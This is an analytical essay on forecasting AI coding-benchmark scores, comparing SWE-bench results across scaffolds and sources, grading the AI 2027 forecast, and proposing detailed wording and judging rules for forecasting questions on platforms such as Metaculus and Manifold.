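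The rate of improvement also depends on which systems count. The figure of 6.5 points a month in early 2026 includes the restricted Mythos Preview. Among public models, scores rose by an average of 3.5 points a month over the four months from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so an 11-point gap would move the resolution date by about three months instead of two. A forecaster should measure the rate with the same kind of score that the question accepts.

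Gaps also shrink as scores approach 100%. These are the differences between Anthropic's own scores and those that Vals AI measured in a minimal scaffold:

| Model | Anthropic's score | Minimal scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | 5.6 |
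| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0 |

The exact agreement for the last two models is probably partly luck, since scores vary between runs. But a large gap is hardly possible when the lower score is already 95%.

One way to allow for the ceiling is to compare odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. Going from 70% to 81% multiplies the odds by about 1.8, from 2.3 to 4.3. The same factor would raise a score of 88% to about 93%, so an 11-point advantage at 70% would shrink to about five points at 88%. This correction is rough, because some of the remaining tasks may be faulty rather than difficult. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, although Claude Opus 5 later scored 97%.

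The rule also assumes that someone keeps measuring both kinds of score. In November 2025, the leading entry on the full leaderboard was 0.8 points short of 80%. At the mid-2025 rate of improvement, that gap should have closed in less than three weeks. Eight months later it remained because nobody had submitted a better result, although several models had passed 80% elsewhere.

### How close was AI 2027?

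In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In a footnote, the group forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared this forecast with a starting score of 72% and a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

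The simplest way to grade the forecast is to divide the actual rise by the predicted rise. The scenario predicted a rise of 13 points, and the benchmark score rose by 2.5, or 19% of the prediction.

Some forum commenters had reached a much more favorable verdict in July 2025. They cited 79.4% for Claude Opus 4 and 80.2% for Sonnet 4, both with selection, and 83.86% for codex-1 with eight attempts. One of them argued that repeated attempts should count here, even though AI Digest's market excluded pass@k, because the footnote was about coding agents, which presumably make more than one attempt.

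Another commenter accepted the Claude scores, as long as the compute was no more expensive than an engineer, but rejected codex-1's because it was a pass@8 score. A third asked why the official SWE-bench site listed no score above about 75%. In August, another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4 had reached only 67.6% in a minimal scaffold.

The next table shows the share of the predicted rise under each figure. The last column replaces the 72% starting value with 63.7%, the single-attempt score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released before the scenario came out.

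| Figure for mid-2025 | Score | Share of rise from 72% | Share of rise from 63.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, minimal scaffold | 67.6% | Below the start | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, single attempt | 74.5% | 19% | 51% |
| Trae, top of the leaderboard | 75.2% | 25% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4, with selection | 79.4% | 57% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with selection | 80.2% | 63% | 77% |
| codex-1, pass@8 | 83.86% | 91% | 95% |

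The starting score matters as much as the final one. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain the source of its 72% starting score, but it is probably the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for the unreleased o3, which AI Digest excluded. If the scenario had excluded it too, the starting score would have been lower, so the forecast would have looked bolder and the actual progress faster.

A possible compromise is to start from the score of the o3 version that OpenAI eventually released, which ForgeCode lists as 69.1%. Measured from there, Opus 4.1 achieved 34% of the predicted rise.

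The commenter was right to reject codex-1's pass@8 score. Codex-1 scored 72.1% in a single attempt, which is 0.1 points above the starting score, so nearly all of the 91% comes from changing the measure between the start and the end. On pass@8 alone there was almost no progress, because o3 had scored 83.6% in the same set of OpenAI results.

There is a stronger case for counting the selected scores, but then the starting score should also be a selected one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's selected score was 70.3%, and the rise from there to 80.2% is 67% of the predicted rise. So for released models, a like-for-like comparison gives about half the predicted rise with single attempts and about two thirds with selection. The 19% figure is defensible only if the question also counts unreleased models and o3's 71.7% came from a single attempt, which the later evidence suggests it did.

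The group was also generous about the deadline. One commenter calculated that the middle of the year was 2 July, but the group counted Opus 4.1, which came out in August. The best single-attempt score by 2 July was Sonnet 4's 72.7%, which covered 5% of the predicted rise from 72%.

None of these figures reached 85%, so the forecast was wrong under every definition. The dispute is about how wrong it was, which matters because the AI Futures Project uses such comparisons to update its expectations about later years.

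The group's own method gives each prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The group averages the multipliers within categories such as computing power and company revenue, then combines the categories. The result for all its quantitative predictions is about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. The group expects a somewhat later date because it thinks growth in computing and staff will slow.

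For a single benchmark, we can also calculate a multiplier from the dates. The scenario allowed about three months from its publication to mid-2025. A public model first passed 85% in a single attempt on 16 April 2026, about a year after publication, when Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. Counting Mythos Preview would make that date only nine days earlier. Progress therefore took about four times as long as forecast, a multiplier of roughly 0.25. This multiplier is close to the 19% from the simple method, but the two could easily have differed, since the simple method uses the score on one day and the date method uses the day a model first passed the threshold.

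Regrading SWE-bench would change the group's overall result only slightly. It is one of 15 individual quantitative predictions, seven of which concern computing power. In a plain average of all 15, raising it from 19% to 63% would add about three percentage points. The choice of averaging method matters more. The group reports that averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but it prefers the categories so that computing power does not dominate.

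### Forecasting two kinds of score separately

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. *Elicitation* means improving a model's scaffold, tools and prompts to get the best performance from it. Most forecasters predict a single number without saying which systems it covers.

The low-elicitation results come from 17 models run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each run could use at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation results add the best scores from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

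They then made each forecast in two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to predict a leading model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Second, they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. The curve flattens near 100%, so this method, unlike the gap-over-rate rule, accounts for the ceiling on scores. When they tested the method on older benchmarks, using only earlier models to predict later ones, the typical error for leading models was about 9.5 points.

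| | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Actual score | 76.4% in a minimal scaffold | 79.2% on the leaderboard, 80.9% from a developer |
| Forecast date for 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Actual date | June 2026 at the earliest | April 2026 (restricted model), June 2026 (public model) |

The high-elicitation forecast for January was six to eight points too high, which is within the method's usual error. Its predicted date for reaching 90% was very close. Mythos Preview passed 90% about a month after that date and Fable 5 about three months after, both well inside the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the actual score was below the forecast in January and then caught up in one jump.

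The low-elicitation forecast was much further off. The actual score in January was 22 points higher than forecast, and a model reached 90% at least 18 months early if Vals AI tested Fable 5 soon after its release. The comparison is inexact because mini-SWE-agent is a different scaffold. The original scaffold's 50-message limit would probably have held newer models back, so they might have scored lower than 76.4% in it. But the limit is unlikely to explain the whole error, because the models also improved at using simple tools.

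Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. They fitted their curves mainly to models that improved through larger training runs, before developers did much to train models to reason at length. They also had data on few leading models. The high-elicitation curve mixes scores from the simple scaffold and from elaborate ones. If elaborate scaffolds were more common for newer models, this would make progress look faster than it was, which could explain why the January forecast was too high.

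The forecasts implied a delay of 22 months between the high-elicitation score reaching 90% and the low-elicitation score doing so. They also predicted a 33-point gap between the two scores in January 2026. The gap-over-rate rule gives the same delay if scores rise by 1.5 points a month, which is close to the actual rate in mid-2025. The actual gap in January was about three to five points, and Fable 5 passed 90% in both kinds of test. In early 2025, a forecaster who read "AI system" as a model in a simple scaffold would have had good reason to add almost two years to the date for 90%, but adding more than about two months would have been wrong.

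## How can a question be worded so that these choices are settled in advance?

A question writer can settle most of these choices by deciding what the question is for, writing a clause for each choice, and naming someone to rule on whatever the clauses miss. The resulting question is about a page long. The sample question below gives a single answer for each of the disputed scores of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

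### Rules for three purposes

A question about benchmark scores needs different rules depending on whether it is meant to track how fast models improve, what AI can do at its best, or what a customer can buy.

| Choice | Progress of models | Best achievable performance | What users can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One named version for all models | Any | The product as sold |
| Attempts | One per task, averaged over several runs | Any number, but one submitted answer | Whatever one ordinary request sets off |
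| Budget | The same generous token limit for all | None | A maximum price per task |
| Availability | Any model the tester can run | Public, or independently tested | On sale at the deadline |
| Source | One independent tester | Highest eligible score from anyone | A tester who uses the product as a customer would |
| Date | Model's release, with time for later tests | Publication of the score | Day on which customers can use it |

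Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison of models has to isolate what the model contributes. They discuss the objection that separating the model from its scaffold is artificial because a scaffold is part of any working agent, and they accept it only for products, since buyers get the whole system. A question about products should therefore be resolved by testing the whole product.

A question's purpose also determines how much the named source matters. Metaculus' checklist for approving questions distinguishes between forecasting a particular source and forecasting the "true answer", which is the default unless the question specifies otherwise. A question about model progress concerns one tester's table, so it should rule out other sources, but a question about the best achievable performance needs several sources because no single tester tries every system.

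### A benchmark with room to improve

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro V2 no longer suit a new question, because the best models solve at least 97% of the tasks. The original SWE-bench Pro has less room for improvement than it seems to. In November 2026, Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* listed a top score of 61.5% in Scale AI's standard scaffold, but also a developer-reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the benchmark's tasks are also faulty. Its name is ambiguous too, because it has both a public and a private task set. According to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private one.

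Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, is a better candidate. Snorkel AI (2026) reported on 30 July that the top model, Claude Opus 5, solved 62.1% of the tasks in a single attempt. Newer models may have beaten that score, so a writer should check the leaderboard on the day the question opens.

Senior SWE-Bench has two main scores. The *basic solve rate* ignores design, while the *tasteful solve rate* also includes a judge's view of the code's quality. On 7 July, Ehrenberg (2026) ranked Fable 5 first in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, with a tasteful solve rate of 29.1%, although GPT-5.5 led on the basic rate by 56.8% to 46.5%. A question that asked only for "the top score" would therefore have had two answers.

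Scores for the same model can also change. Snorkel AI described Opus 5's result as a 40% improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a basic solve rate of about 44% for the older model. Ehrenberg had reported 39.8% for it three weeks earlier. A different effort setting might explain the change.

### A model question

The following question is about the best achievable performance.

*Will an AI system reach 85% on Senior SWE-Bench by 31 December 2027?*

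- *Purpose.* This question is about what AI can do at its best, whatever it costs and whatever software surrounds the model.
- *Score.* The basic solve rate must be at least 85% before rounding. The tasteful solve rate does not count.
- *Scaffold.* Any scaffold counts, and several models may work together. No human may help during a run, and the system may not look up published solutions to the tasks.
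- *Attempts and selection.* A system may make any number of attempts but must submit one answer per task, chosen without any information from the hidden tests. If a tester publishes several full runs of one system, their average counts. If the published description leaves it unclear whether a score meets these conditions, the score does not count until someone clears this up.
- *Budget.* There is no limit on tokens, time or money, apart from any limit in the benchmark's own rules.
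- *Availability.* A developer's own score counts only if anyone can sign up to use the model. For any other model, a tester independent of the developer must have run the model or marked its answers. The scaffold need not be public.
- *Task version.* The tasks and marking rules are those in force on 1 January 2027. A later version counts if repairs have changed or removed no more than 5% of the tasks. Tasks that a tester leaves out count as failures.
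- *Source and fallback.* The highest eligible score counts, whether it comes from Snorkel AI, another independent tester or a developer. If nobody has tested any model released in the six months before the deadline, the judges estimate whether the best eligible system would have reached 85%.
- *Date.* The score's publication date counts, not the date of the run. The model must also meet the availability rule by the deadline. If the developer later withdraws the model, the answer stays the same.
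- *Corrections.* The judges wait 30 days after the first qualifying score. If the publisher corrects or withdraws the score in that time, the new figure counts. Later corrections do not change the answer, and neither do faults that people find in the tasks. Suspected memorisation matters only if the publisher lowers the score because of it.
- *Unclear cases.* Three named judges decide by majority within two weeks. They follow the clauses where these apply, and the stated purpose where they do not. They publish and date every clarification.

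The threshold is 85% instead of 95% because a new benchmark may contain faulty tasks that no system can pass. "Before rounding" settles scores that just miss the threshold, and "at least" settles exact ties. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* also settled ties, by putting a score on the boundary between two bands into the higher band.

The 30-day wait gives companies time to fix technical problems. Epoch AI found that the services through which testers reach a model are the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models, and that companies fix these bugs over time. The version clause is easiest to apply if the tester keeps good records. Epoch AI numbers each version of its SWE-bench Verified set-up and dates the changes. In its note on version 2.0.3, for example, it said it did not expect the changes to affect existing scores.

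The fallback matters because a source may not provide the required data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had written on many topics. Three had to be annulled because the required data were not available, and in two of those cases the named source had never published such data.

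### Three past scores under the same rules

To apply the model question to past cases, SWE-bench Verified replaces Senior SWE-Bench, and the threshold and deadline change to fit each case.

| Past score | Threshold and deadline | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 71.7% | 70% by 31 December 2024 | NO | Unreleased model with only OpenAI's own score |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2% | 80% by 31 May 2025 | YES | Public model, one answer per task, selected without the hidden tests |
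| Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9% | 90% by 30 April 2026 | NO | Restricted-access model with only Anthropic's own score |

The availability clause excludes o3's 71.7% score, so nobody has to find out whether it was the best of five attempts. Anthropic never published the number of parallel sessions for Sonnet 4. That number could have decided the answer under a wage cap, but it doesn't matter here.

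If Mythos Preview had not counted, the 90% threshold would not have been met until Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic suspended that model three days later, but the suspension would not have changed how the question resolved.

These answers depend on the question's purpose. A question about model progress that relied on one tester's minimal scaffold would have excluded all three scores. A question about what users can buy would also have excluded Sonnet 4's 80.2%, unless customers could buy the same selection procedure.

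### Fitting the question to a platform

The clause on judges would have to change on Metaculus, because the site's writing guide reserves decisions for its administrators. For questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group authorized to resolve them. On Manifold, the market's creator normally decides. If the creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators can decide about a week after the market closes, but only if they all agree. Otherwise the market resolves as N/A, which returns everyone's stake.

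Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This limit is tight, because the expert who checked questions for Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. The model question should usually meet it, because a resolver can start with one leaderboard and a few announcements, but it would take too long if the judges had to estimate a missing score.

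Metaculus and Manifold differ on how far an open question can be changed. Under Metaculus' limits on clarifications, administrators could probably explain how the attempts rule applies to a new product that writes several drafts internally, but not add a budget limit after a company has published an expensive winning score. Forecasters who notice a problem should report it early, since Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints first raised after a question has closed. Manifold is more permissive. In its *Guidance for running a market*, it expects creators to clarify criteria that are vague or that events have made unworkable.

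*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys AI experts every month. The question has several of the clauses recommended here. It names Epoch AI as the source, with FRI and a panel of experts as the fallback, and it covers only the three existing tiers of problems, even if testers use a planned fourth tier later. FRI can also reword a question when it asks it again the next year.

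### What should developers disclose?

A resolver can apply these clauses only if developers describe their tests. Zhang and colleagues propose that every submission to a benchmark include a *Harness Card*, a form that describes the scaffold in seven parts:

- *Execution* covers the machine environment, network access, time limits and maximum number of steps.
- *Tools* covers the list of tools and how the scaffold reports errors.
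- *Context* covers how much text the model can read, how the scaffold shortens it, and any lasting memory.
- *Scheduling* covers the main loop, retries and the rule for stopping.
- *Observability* covers the logs that let outsiders check a failure.
- *Verification* covers self-checks, test runs and the final check of the patch.
- *Governance* covers permissions and points where a human must approve an action.

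The card for their own full scaffold, for example, lists limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of context.

But the card was not designed for forecasting questions. It has no field for the number of parallel attempts, the method of choosing among them, the cost per task or the number of tasks left out. A question writer would need to ask for these as well.

The model question requires only the facts that its clauses depend on. If it counted only scores with a complete card, a developer could prevent a YES by leaving a field blank, and forecasters would have to predict how much companies will disclose.

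### Alternatives to one strict definition

*Paired questions* differ in a single clause. For example, one might allow selection among several attempts while the other allows only one. Every system that qualifies under the stricter rule also qualifies under the looser one, so the looser question is at least as likely to resolve YES. If forecasters give the looser question 60% and the stricter one 45%, they see a 15% chance that the answer will depend on whether selection is allowed. A pair that differs in the scaffold would need a source that runs the same models in both scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues recommend that testers run at least two models in at least two scaffolds, which would supply those scores.

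The main drawback of asking a pair of questions is the extra time forecasters need. The median expert in FRI's surveys spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, or roughly eight minutes each, including written reasons. The second question in a pair should take less time because the background is the same. Metaculus can put both on one page as a question group, score them separately and let people answer only one.

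On Manifold, a pair of similar questions can also reduce liquidity, the funds available for trades. Manifold adds 20 mana, its play currency, for each of a market's first 50 traders, up to 1,000 mana, but may withhold this from a market that nearly duplicates another.

*Scores at several budgets* would show how performance depends on cost. Snorkel AI charts its top models at every effort level. It lists an output cost, presumably per task, of $1.80 for Opus 5 at high effort and $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort. A $1 limit would admit Sol but exclude the leading result. However, forecasting scores at three budgets could take up to three times as much work, and a tester would have to keep paying for all the runs.

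A *named panel* can decide cases that the rules don't cover. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat by the end of 2021, in which the two sides had to bring in an arbiter to settle what the words meant. Naming the judges at the start avoids an argument over who should decide. But the panel still needs time to gather the evidence and agree, and forecasters may end up predicting the judges' opinions.

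*Annulment* takes the resolver the least work and treats both sides equally, but it leaves the forecasts unscored. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%.

Annulment can also distort the remaining forecasts. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of passing a threshold, and in half of the cases where it passes, the source stops updating before it lists the winning score. If the source never stops in the other cases, 30% of all cases resolve YES, 40% resolve NO and 30% are annulled. A forecaster who expects this should answer 43%, because only 30 of every 70 scored cases resolve YES. Under the model question, the judges make an estimate instead, which takes longer but keeps cases in the record that would otherwise be annulled.

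For most purposes, one strict question with named judges is probably enough. A second question is worth adding when the answer is likely to depend on a single clause.

### Do long rules do more harm than good?

*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that vague rules make traders study the resolver instead of the events being forecast. Several commenters replied that precision has drawbacks too, because long criteria take time to write and read, so people create fewer questions and some forecasters stay away.

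Detailed rules can also miss the important case. One commenter described a market on the exchange Kalshi on whether student debt would be forgiven. The rules defined broad debt relief carefully, but also required a law or an executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and many traders lost money even though they had been right about the event they cared about.

Careful checking does not prevent every misunderstanding. FRI vets its questions extensively, but Murphy and colleagues still had to drop one about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

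A partial answer is to keep the title and purpose short and put the details in fine print, as Metaculus recommends. In its checklist, Metaculus also tells writers to remove any complication that doesn't make the question more insightful. In the model question, a casual forecaster can read the purpose and the clauses on attempts and availability, and leave the rest to the judges.

Shared definitions could shorten the text further. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* describe a dictionary of AI forecasting terms with numbered versions, so a question can keep the definition that applied when people made their forecasts. However, the dictionary was still at an unstable early version, and readers have to look up every term a question borrows.

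No list of clauses will cover every new practice, so the question also has to include guidance for judges when no clause applies. *Systematizing Epistemics*, another LessWrong post, recommends following the question's intent in such cases, while Metaculus keeps to the written text whenever it can. The model question combines the two approaches by stating its purpose in the text and having judges rely on it only where no clause applies.

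A scaffold might, for example, keep notes from one task and use them on the next. No clause in the model question covers this, but the purpose allows any software, so the judges should accept the score. They should reject the score if the notes recorded which answers had passed the hidden tests, because the system would then be using forbidden information.

The objection is strongest for casual questions, where a misunderstanding does little harm. But on a benchmark where eligible scores may differ by 10 or 20 points, a forecaster who doesn't read the rules may be predicting the wrong number.
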